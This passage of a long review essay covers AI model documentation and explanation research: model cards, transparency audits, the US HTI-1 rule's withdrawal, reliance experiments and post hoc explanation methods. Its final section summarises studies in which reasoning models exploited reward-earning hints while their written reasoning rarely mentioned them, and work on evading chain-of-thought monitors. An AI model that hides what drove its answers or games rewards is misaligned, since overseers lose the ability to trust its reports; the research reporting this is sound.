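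American developers also leave some documents unpublished. Wan and colleagues found that Meta had published no technical report for Llama 4, although it had published one for Llama 2 that described its rules for the model's behaviour. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on the danger of losing control of a model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the accusation, which is not a legal finding.

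OpenAI published the Astra system card, so the accusation concerns particular assessments. An auditor who checked only whether a card existed would have missed this. The issue matters under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

Few audits measure whether documents are out of date, but six of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index disclosed no system for numbering and retiring versions of their models. A bank that rents one of these models online may not know whether the model card describes the version its customers are using.

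Audits go out of date as well. The 2025 index scored OpenAI for o3 and Anthropic for Claude 4, and both companies have since replaced those models several times. The scores are evidence of how the companies behaved in 2025, so a buyer should not use them to judge a card from autumn 2026.

### A complete card can be false

Suppose two vendors offer the bank the same passport model, which has a 23% error rate for group B. The first vendor fills in all nine sections of its model card but gives the rate as 3%. The second reports 23% but leaves out its training data and ethical considerations. A completeness audit would give the first vendor nine out of nine and the second seven, so a bank that chose by score would pick the vendor that misreported the error rate.

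To find the error, someone has to test the figure against the model. The bank could run the check on 40 genuine applicants from group B. It would expect about one wrong rejection if the rate were 3% and about nine if it were 23%, so even this small test would usually expose the first vendor. The bank could also ask for the original test records, but it would have to trust that they were complete.

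An auditor would have credited OpenAI's Astra card for reporting medical scores even before OpenAI found the error in its test setup, because the wrong scores appeared in the same place as the right ones.

Another case is Perplexity, whose browser agent Staufer and colleagues audited. Perplexity publishes identifiers that let websites recognise its automated visitors. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, documented visits by undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic identifiers to evade blocks. The published identifiers could all be correct and still mislead a website owner who assumed the list was complete. Cloudflare could detect the undeclared crawlers because it could observe the traffic, but reading the list would not have revealed them.

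Errors of this kind can be accidental. Wan and colleagues themselves give Anthropic's score as 43 in one passage and 46 in another, and Meta's as both 28 and 31, although their paper describes its methods in detail. A reader who saw only one of the passages would have no reason to doubt the number.

### Why developers withhold information

Developers give several reasons for leaving information out. In the 2025 index, Anthropic's standard answer for 27 of the 100 indicators was that the information was proprietary. Google acknowledged withholding information on 30 indicators and sometimes gave a more specific reason. It argued that details about its training data could help people plant harmful material in the data, and that exact figures for computing power could help competitors and attackers work out how it builds its models.

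Security is a strong reason to withhold some details, such as the questions and correct answers from a test on making biological weapons. But a developer can usually report how many questions there were, who graded the answers and how experts scored. STREAM allows a developer to withhold sensitive details and still get credit if a third party confirms them. Eight of the 13 companies in the index, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models from theft, so they evidently consider some disclosure about security safe.

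In November 2026 OpenAI published a model card with test results for a system that detects images of child sexual abuse. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that the field had relied on a few opaque systems whose makers were reluctant to be the first to publish. Their enthusiasm is to be expected, since one of them, Margaret Mitchell, led the original proposal for model cards. Still, the card shows that a developer can report how well a system works without releasing the test images, which are illegal to possess in most countries.

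Trade secret claims are harder to assess from outside. IBM earned every point for the resources behind its model and published an estimated cost of $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. But that model is small, and a company spending far more to stay ahead of its rivals has more to lose from disclosure. This makes Google's concern about computing figures plausible. The concern is less convincing for basic facts about a model's limits, which customers need and competitors could largely discover by using the product.

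Wan and colleagues infer from the companies' situation that they withhold information partly because of litigation, though the companies did not give this reason themselves. Authors and publishers have sued several developers over training data, so a detailed list of sources could become evidence against them. Published risk results could also help someone harmed by a model to bring a claim. A company's lawyers may sensibly advise it not to disclose such information, which makes the gaps in its documents less likely to be oversights. The passport vendor has the strongest legal reason to omit the 23% figure, even though applicants in group B most need to see it.

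Confidential disclosure could resolve part of this conflict. A regulator or independent tester could examine the training data or full test results without publishing them, much as the EU Court of Justice requires companies to show disputed trade secrets to an authority or court. The public would still have to trust the examiner's conclusion, but the examiner could check the vendor's 3% figure against the vendor's test records, which someone with only the card cannot do.

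## Does documentation change what people understand and do?

Suppose the passport vendor publishes a complete and accurate model card, including the 23% error rate for group B. The card could help applicants in two ways. The vendor's engineers might notice the gap while compiling the figures and fix the model before selling it. Or the bank's buyer might read the card and choose another vendor, or at least have staff review every rejection. Researchers have studied both effects, but mostly with a few dozen people or fewer doing set tasks. There is some evidence about what people notice when they write or read documentation, but very little about what they do afterwards.

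### Engineers with a datasheet

Boyd's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), examined engineers' *ethical sensitivity*, meaning how readily they notice, analyse and act on the aspects of their work that affect society. An engineer can manage one of these steps and fail at the next. At the passport vendor, an engineer might notice that few training photos show people from group B but not realise that this will raise the group's error rate. Another might realise this and still release the model.

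In the 2021 paper *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, Boyd gave 23 engineers an engineering problem and a dataset she knew was ethically problematic, and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Eleven of them also had a datasheet describing the data. They referred to it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12.

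The engineers without a datasheet also found problems, so the datasheet added to an existing awareness. Engineers who mention problems more often may not fix them more often. They may also be more careful when a researcher is listening than when they are working alone before a deadline.

With groups this small, even a large difference can be due to chance. Suppose nine of the 11 engineers with a datasheet (82%) had spotted a particular fault, compared with five of the 12 without one (42%). If the datasheet made no difference, a result at least this unusual would still occur about 9% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples.

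The engineers in Boyd's study also read a datasheet that someone else had written, so her result supports giving datasheets to the next developer who uses the data. It doesn't show that writing one makes the original developer think harder.

### People who write the documents

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them document data by answering questions from *Datasheets for Datasets*. The participants did not connect the questions with the ethical concerns behind them, and often struggled to provide the information that someone unfamiliar with the data would need. A passport engineer in the same position might correctly record that the photos are labeled by skin type but not think to count the photos of each type.

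Model cards have a section on ethical considerations. In *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models*, Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024) held eight interviews in which each participant played the developer of an AI model for either loan applications or university admissions. *Using model cards for ethical reflection*, an earlier paper with the same two scenarios, found that developers were selective about ethical issues. The ethics section of a card may therefore reflect its author's priorities as much as the model's risks.

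Interviews like these can show how developers reason, but finding out how much of that reasoning the card prompted would require a comparison with developers who did the same task without a card.

Another approach is to prompt developers while they are still writing code. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) introduces DocML, a tool for JupyterLab, a program in which data scientists write and run code. DocML nudges users to complete the sections of a model card, especially those on ethics, and links the card to the code it describes. These links matter because a card goes out of date when someone changes the code without updating the card.

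In a laboratory study, Bhat and colleagues found that DocML benefited the long-term quality and accountability of documentation. The long-term benefit is a forecast, since a laboratory session is too short for a model card to go out of date. The benefit is also to the documentation, not necessarily to the model it describes.

Heger's participants wanted documentation to fit into their existing tools, which supports the idea behind DocML. They also wanted it to be automatic wherever possible, but this could defeat the purpose, because engineers will not think about a question they never see. A sensible tool would fill in the version number and test scores automatically and leave a person to explain who might be harmed.

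### Readers of model cards

Most model cards assume formal training in machine learning, which many people who now choose and use language models don't have. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), by Crisan and colleagues, examined whether cards that let readers explore the documentation and try the model themselves would suit these people better. The researchers first consulted experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics, then ran a separate study with non-expert analysts who use language models at work.

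Across both studies, 30 people worked with different versions of standard and interactive cards, thinking aloud and answering questions. The researchers sorted their comments into themes such as guidance, understandability, scepticism and trust, and turned these into design guidelines. This is good evidence about where readers get stuck. But the studies didn't score how much participants understood, so they can't establish that interactive cards work better.

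Letting readers try the model can also mislead them. If the bank's buyer tests the passport check on five genuine applicants from group B, there is a 27% chance (0.77⁵) that all five will pass, and he may decide that the reported problem is exaggerated. An interactive card therefore still needs the table of error rates.

### Trust in the right systems

A good model card should raise trust in good models and lower it in bad ones. Researchers call this *calibrated trust*, and it lets people rely on models appropriately. Studies need at least two models of different quality to measure it, because otherwise a card that made every model look better would count as a success.

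Suppose 60% of buyers would accept each of two passport models before reading about them. One works well for everyone, and the other wrongly rejects 23% of group B. After reading the model cards, 80% accept the first and 75% accept the second. The cards have raised trust in both models but made buyers only five points better at telling them apart. More useful cards might lead 80% to accept the first model and 20% to accept the second.

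For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others about labels indicating that an AI system had passed an audit. The labels raised people's trust in the systems and their willingness to use them, more so when the stakes were high. The added trust is helpful if the audit was sound. But someone who saw the bank's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might also trust its scorecard more, even if nobody had tested it.

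Accurate figures can mislead in a similar way. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) reports a crowdsourced experiment in which participants saw explanations of a biased model. One group saw a basic version, another also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw everything the researchers had prepared. The researchers expected the extra detail to make people see the model as fairer and more useful than it was, and the paper's title gives their conclusion. The 5% average on the passport check's model card could have the same effect if shown without the figures for each group.

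Presentation can also work in the other direction. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested charts explaining biased models, with and without explicit values for the model's output and for how strongly each factor pushed it up or down. The differences below are in Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual scores:

| Measure | Effect of explicit values |
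|---|---|
| Comprehension | +0.68 |
| Noticing bias | +0.22 |
| Trust | −0.26 |

The readers understood the model much better and trusted it slightly less, which was appropriate because the model was biased. The effect on noticing bias was small, though, so many people presumably understood the chart but missed the unfairness.

The evidence that warning people about a model's limits helps calibrate their trust is fragile. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) examined how lay users respond when they learn of such limits. Trust differed between two of the experiment's conditions (p = 0.020), but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for other factors, including each person's general tendency to trust (p = 0.115).

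Most of these experiments are about explanations or labels, so they are only indirect evidence about model cards. No randomised study appears to have measured whether a model card or system card changed a real decision to buy or deploy an AI system. The closest study is the Hugging Face experiment on downloads, which was not randomised and gave mixed results.

Such a trial would not have to be very large. If 30% of buyers without a card turned down the biased passport model and 50% of buyers with one did, researchers would need about 90 buyers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It would be harder to recruit 180 people who buy AI systems professionally and then find out what they installed.

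### Mandatory model cards in American hospitals

The United States has come close to testing on a national scale whether documentation changes what people understand and do, though without a comparison group. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies software for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so most large developers seek it.

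In January 2024 ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* page calls the rule's transparency requirements for predictive algorithms the "first of its kind". From January 2025, a developer whose certified software included a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes" about it. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post by Nonalgorithmic, summarises these as covering who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performed, and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

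For example, a children's hospital might be considering a tool that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital could look up the tool's source attributes, find that the developer had validated it only on adults, and either reject it or test it on its own patients before using it.

ONC had estimated that hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models and that this would save up to $3 billion over ten years. For that to happen, someone at the hospital has to read the attributes, understand them and choose a better tool because of them. Nurses then have to act on the alerts, and patients have to benefit. If each of these five steps happened 70% of the time, only about 17% of the possible benefit would remain.

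### Why ONC withdrew the requirement

On 29 December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, ONC proposed removing it in a rule known as HTI-5. One reason it gave in the Federal Register (2025) was that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. It also knew of no evidence that the requirement had improved care, for instance by getting hospitals to drop a poor algorithm. ONC concluded that it had been wrong to assume that hospitals and clinicians would find the information valuable.

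This is weaker than it sounds, because hospitals may have looked at the attributes without leaving any public evidence. They have little reason to publish how they choose software. ONC cited no survey of hospitals and no log of who had opened the attributes, though software can easily record that. It relied on a letter from the EHR Association for the claim that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use them. The association represents the developers who had to supply the information, and they stood to save money if ONC accepted the claim, though it may well be true.

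Better evidence that people used the attributes might not have saved the requirement, because ONC also had reasons unrelated to use. Developers had told it that the requirement was burdensome, held back innovation, and applied to certified software but not to similar tools sold by other companies. Uneven coverage could equally be a reason to extend the requirement, but ONC pointed out that its legal powers are limited. ONC also wanted to comply with a 2025 executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

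The California Department of Justice (2026) urged the federal government to keep the model cards, calling their removal "a step backwards for accountability". According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed the proposal, and some argued that ONC had the wrong readers in mind. A nurse on a night shift won't study training data before responding to an alert, but the hospital's purchasing, governance and safety staff need that information because they decide whether nurses see the alert at all.

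This is the strongest objection, and HTI-1 supports it, since much of the rule's expected benefit was to come from hospitals selecting better tools. An administrator who opened the attributes once, before signing a contract, would have used them as intended, but figures on use during care would barely reflect that.

ONC finalised the removal anyway on 26 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC acknowledged the value of transparency in its final reasons but maintained that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a federal rule against discrimination. But many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. ONC also removed the requirement to manage risks. According to *ONC Finalizes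 HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), this ends federal certification checks on how developers monitor whether a tool's performance drifts.

The $1.55 billion in that title is the estimated saving from all of HTI-5. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven more, most of which have nothing to do with AI. Comparing this saving with the $3 billion once expected from better sepsis models would therefore be a mistake. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed several of the changes but did not mention model cards.

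Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, as the bank can with its vendors. A large hospital group will probably get it, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may not employ anyone who knows what to ask for.

A different federal programme shows what better evidence could look like. Medicare is testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Through a lawsuit, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records that include results from the system's use in Texas. The AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians then reviewed cases and approved more than half of those the AI had not, raising the total to 84%. If ONC had collected similar figures on sepsis alerts before and after January 2025, it could have checked whether hospitals had moved to better tools.

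### What food labels can teach

Supporters of model cards often compare them to nutrition labels, which researchers have studied far more thoroughly. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) combined 60 studies of labels on packages, menus and other displays. Labelling reduced energy intake by 6.6% and fat intake by 10.6%, and raised vegetable consumption by 13.5%. It had no clear effect on several other outcomes, including fruit consumption.

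A later Cochrane systematic review of 25 studies, *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller effect. Calorie labels led people to select 1.8% less energy, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal. Few diners would notice a reduction this small, but it could still be worthwhile across a whole population.

The larger effect may be on manufacturers. In the studies that Shangguan and colleagues combined, labelling was associated with a 64.3% fall in the artificial trans fat in products and an 8.9% fall in sodium. Only a few studies measured this, and manufacturers were also under pressure from bad publicity and new laws on trans fat, so the falls can't be attributed to labels alone. Still, the findings suggest that a label can help people who never read it, because a company may change a recipe to avoid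 printing an embarrassing number.

The passport vendor could react the same way. If every vendor had to publish its error rate for group B, and a rival's was 6%, improving the model might cost less than losing customers over its own 23% rate. This would work only if all vendors measured the rate the same way and made the results public. HTI-1 required developers to show source attributes only to users of the software, which put much less public pressure on them than a label on a supermarket shelf would.

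AI documentation is also likely to have less effect than food labels. The passport check's overall error rate depends on how many of the bank's applicants belong to group B, whereas a tin of soup contains the same amount of salt whoever buys it. A vendor can update its model overnight after a customer has bought it. And a hospital may choose a sepsis tool only once in several years, so it has less chance to learn from experience than shoppers, who choose food every week.

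Model cards differ most from food labels in who bears the consequences of ignoring them. A person who ignores the salt content of soup mostly harms herself. The bank's buyer reads the model card, but the applicants from group B are the ones wrongly rejected. Even a buyer who understands the card perfectly has little reason to act on it if these rejections cost the bank little. A law that penalised the bank for them might do more than a clearer card, although the card could help prove that the bank knew about the problem.

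### Which outcomes researchers have measured

A document can succeed at an early step and fail at a later one, so the table separates five outcomes.

| Outcome | Measured for AI documentation? | Best available evidence | Still unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Yes, in a small study | Engineers with a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often | How often buyers and hospital committees open the documents at work |
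| Comprehension | Only indirectly | Interviews about model cards; test scores for charts that explain a model | Whether readers of a card can correctly answer questions about it |
| Choice | Only indirectly | Conflicting results on downloads; greater stated willingness to use systems with a certification label | Real decisions to buy, deploy or reject a system |
| Behaviour | Only for writing documentation | Benefits from DocML in a laboratory study | Whether developers fix their models, or users check outputs more carefully |
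| Harm | No | ONC's forecast of savings on sepsis, which it later said hospitals were not achieving | Wrongful rejections, missed diagnoses and other injuries, with and without documentation |

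## Do explanations of AI outputs help users, and are they accurate?

Researchers have tested explanations of individual AI outputs on thousands of people, far more than have taken part in studies of model cards. Most of these experiments measure whether people make better decisions with an explanation than without one. Other research checks whether the explanations accurately describe the model. A bank needs good results on both, because a loan officer might approve every score without reading an accurate explanation, or trust a wrong score because of an inaccurate one.

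### How reliance experiments work

Researchers start with a set of decisions whose right answers they already know. Some participants decide alone, some see an AI's recommendation, and others see the recommendation with an explanation. The researchers also score the AI on its own. The bank could do this with 100 old loan files, asking officers to predict which borrowers repaid. These results are invented:

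| Who decides | Right predictions accepted (of 80) | Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | – | – | 75 |
| AI alone | – | – | 80 |
| Officers with the AI's prediction | 72 | 12 | 80 |
| Officers with the prediction and an explanation | 76 | 16 | 80 |

There are only two possible answers, so an officer who rejects a wrong prediction gets the file right. With the explanation, officers accepted four more right predictions and four more wrong ones, so the number of files they got right stayed at 80. Overreliance, the share of wrong predictions that people accept, rose from 60% to 80%. A useful explanation would lead officers to accept more right predictions and fewer wrong ones.

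Explanations can seem more helpful than they are when a study doesn't report how accurate the AI is on its own. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier studies reporting that explanations improved people's decisions. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and people with an AI's help 75%, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often, even a meaningless explanation, will raise their accuracy.

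Experimenters can avoid this by controlling how often the AI is right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), each participant saw four right answers and four wrong ones from a language model, so someone who accepted them all would score 50%. One group saw the model's written reasoning with each answer, and another saw a summary of that reasoning. Participants also rated their trust in the system, an attitude that can change even if people keep accepting the same answers.

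### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people, most of whom estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about each apartment or eight. The predictions were the same in every group, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

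People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who were given an eight-fact model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have made them more accurate on ordinary apartments, where its estimates were better than theirs.

The last apartment in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels, had the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the formula's prediction.

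Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at. When they added a line of text pointing out that the apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they had to write down their own estimates first.

Both fixes would be cheap for the bank. The officer's screen could flag applicants with a rare combination of income, debt and job history, and it could prompt him for his own view of the file before showing the score. But the participants were members of the public recruited online, and experienced officers might notice an unusual file without help.

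### When a confidence figure does as well

In their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. In one, participants judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| The same, with the most influential words highlighted | 88% |

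People and the AI together did better than either alone, as designers hope. Highlighting words did not clearly improve the result, since the difference between 89% and 88% could easily be chance. On beer reviews and logic questions from the American law school admission test, explaining the AI's preferred answer helped people when that answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On book reviews, people with explanations did better when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help, and seeing a few obvious ones may have made them more careful.

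Bansal and colleagues also tried giving participants reasons for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. Participants agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended. But doubting an answer helps only if people can then find a better one, and participants' accuracy did not improve.

Participants often liked explanations that did not help them. On the law questions, 63% of those who saw an expert-written explanation of this kind said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only a confidence figure, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A bank that evaluated its officers' screen with a satisfaction survey could therefore conclude that the screen worked when it had not improved their decisions.

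### Making the check cheaper

Some researchers concluded from these results that overreliance is a fixed habit of mind. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues instead that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If reading an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without doing either. An explanation should reduce overreliance only when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

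One study used mazes to test whether explanations reduce overreliance on AI, meaning acceptance of its wrong answers. A simulated AI showed participants which exit each maze led to, and was wrong in a fifth of cases. For some participants, it also highlighted the route as an explanation. The highlighting reduced overreliance in large mazes, which take a long time to solve by hand, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones.

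People accepted more wrong answers when the explanation gave the route as a list of directions ("left, left, up") than when it highlighted the same route. The list was no better than no explanation. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more money for being right.

Errors were unusually easy to spot in the maze explanations. Whenever the AI was wrong, its highlighted route went straight through a wall, so anyone who followed the line would see the mistake. Credit score explanations have no such visible sign of error. If a credit agency has mixed up two customers, the screen will correctly show that a 45% debt ratio lowered the applicant's score by 45 points, and nothing in that explanation will look wrong. The officer would find the error only by comparing the ratio with the applicant's bank statements. Linking each figure to its source document would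 make that comparison quick, and would probably help the officer more than a longer explanation.

A bank can also force people to check the AI's recommendations. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that added steps to make people think before they could rely on the AI, such as a wait before the explanation appeared. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but also fewer right ones, and they performed best in the conditions they liked least. Pay and targets matter too, because an officer judged on files per hour has a good reason to skip the checks.

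### Averages across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, using Hedges' *g*, an effect size similar to Cohen's *d*. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). Including an explanation with the AI's output made no significant difference to either result.

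The comparison depended heavily on who was better at the task. In one of the studies, people and AI worked together on both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to overrule the AI, which gives the bank a reason to assign difficult files to its best officers, however the AI's output is displayed.

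Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should spend less time on explanations. An average effect near zero can also arise when explanations help in some settings and hurt in others, as one would expect from the maze experiments. The results varied widely between experiments, and there were too few studies to test whether the effect of an explanation depends on the kind of AI giving it.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), the same team's follow-up, covers 420 papers on generative AI, which the team used AI agents to find and analyse. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). This time, however, the gain over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

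This association doesn't show that explanations caused the gain, because experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as the task or the participants. The team calls the analysis exploratory. The comparison is also with people working alone, so it has the same problem as the hotel-review example. If the AI was better than the participants, an explanation that merely persuaded them would raise their scores. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

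### Explanations written by language models

A chatbot can produce a fluent explanation for any answer, right or wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to agree with the model in both cases, more confident, and less likely to ask a follow-up question. If the bank's chatbot wrongly told an applicant that she qualified for a loan and gave plausible reasons, she would be less likely to ask a question that would expose the mistake.

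People relied less on wrong answers when the response came with sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions are difficult to use deliberately, and people may miss them in a long, technical answer.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that access to sources may help people identify incorrect answers, but that citations can also increase trust when the cited material gives only weak support. For example, the bank's chatbot might link to the right lending document but state the wrong early repayment fee. A customer who trusted the answer because of the link, without opening it, would be worse off than if they had seen no link and phoned the bank.

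Making sources easier to check has changed users' trust more clearly than their behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that breaks a language model's answers about research papers into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on it did not differ significantly. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate change in reliance. The result is still a reason not to treat lower trust as proof that people are checking the answers.

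In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants rated how much they trusted answers built from retrieved documents, before and after seeing an explanation. Their ratings did not always match the quality of the answers, and some participants ignored the explanation because they felt they already knew the subject.

Admitting uncertainty is simpler than explaining an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a language model. When the model's answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

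Hedging helps users only if the hedges appear mainly on wrong answers. A chatbot might give 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and hedge on 25, including 15 of the wrong ones. A customer who checks only the hedged answers would find 15 mistakes in 25 checks. If the chatbot hedged on 25 answers at random, she would find about five. If it hedged on all 100, she would soon stop noticing the hedges.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments in which people knew they were in a study. Records of real conversations show what users typed next, but rarely what they believed or did afterwards.

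### Two methods, two main reasons

In the law-question experiment, participants found the explanations useful even though an expert had written them without reference to how the AI reached its answers. This shows that an explanation's appeal depends little on its accuracy. The bank must give the applicant more than an explanation that seems useful, since both Regulation B and the EU Court of Justice require lenders to give the reasons they actually applied.

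With a neural network, the bank would have to get those reasons from a post hoc method, and different methods can give different answers. The scorecard formula from the explainability plan can show why, although it can be understood without such a method. One kind of method measures how much a one-unit change in each factor (£1,000, one percentage point or one year) would change the score. Another measures how far each factor pushes the applicant's score from that of a reference person. The table uses the same applicant (£35,000 income, 45% debt ratio and four years in the job) and average applicant as before. Borrowers who have repaid in full earn £45,000 on average, with a debt ratio of 35% and 15 years in the job.

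| Factor | One more unit | Compared with the average applicant | Compared with borrowers who repaid in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +2 | −10 | −20 |
| Debt ratio | −3 | −45 | −30 |
| Years in job | +5 | −10 | −55 |
| Main reason | Years in job | Debt ratio | Years in job |

All the figures are correct, but each column measures something different, so an applicant whose letter gave only "the main reason" would not know which measure the bank had used. The ranking in the first column also depends on the units. If the bank counted time in the job in months instead of years, one more month would add only 0.4 points, and time in the job would drop from first place to last.

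*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) applied six popular post hoc explanation methods to models for tables, text and images. It compared whether the methods picked the same features as most important, ranked them in the same order, and agreed on the direction in which each feature pushed the output. The methods often disagreed. The data scientists in the study had no principled way to settle disagreements and mostly relied on habits, such as using a favourite method.

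The scorecard's formula determines what each number means, but a neural network has no equivalent reference. Two lenders could therefore use the same network, choose different explanation methods, and give the same applicant different reasons. Each could show a regulator that it had used a recognised method. A rule that requires the "principal reasons" needs to define what makes a reason principal, at least for models that nobody can interpret directly.

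### When the explainer has something to lose

The bank in this example has a motive to compare the applicant with the average applicant, because its letter will then cite her debts and she will probably blame herself. If the bank instead compares her with borrowers who repaid in full, the letter will cite her time in her current job. That would invite a complaint, since the points the bank gives for time in the current job may put some mothers at a disadvantage.

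Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post hoc explanations cannot deliver the transparency that laws are meant to achieve in adversarial contexts, where the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposing interests. Most disputes over a refused loan fit this description. Because there is usually no single correct post hoc explanation, the company can choose the method, its settings and the reference group, and keep the combination that looks best.

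Lenders have an incentive to choose explanations that flatter them, but a regulator could limit that choice by requiring them to fix the method, settings and reference group in advance and use them for every applicant. A lender then couldn't search for a flattering reason after receiving a complaint, though it could still choose a flattering method at the start. To catch that, an examiner would need to run the model, and with that access she may learn more by testing it directly. For example, she could change only the applicant's years in the job across 1,000 files and count how many decisions change.

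### Does a model's written reasoning mention what changed its answer?

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before answering. This seems like an ideal explanation because the model produces it on the way to the answer rather than afterwards. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether it can be trusted.

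The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to the hinted one.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases to see whether it mentions relying on the hint.

The comparison makes it very likely that the hint caused the change, so reasoning that doesn't mention the hint leaves out a real cause. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint changed the answer, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

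Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings, their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

Both of those models are old, and their rates should not be applied to current ones. The hints were also easy to use, because a model can copy an answer without reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) tested hints that were harder to use. When a model had to work through several steps to use the hint, the steps appeared in its written reasoning, where a monitor could find them.

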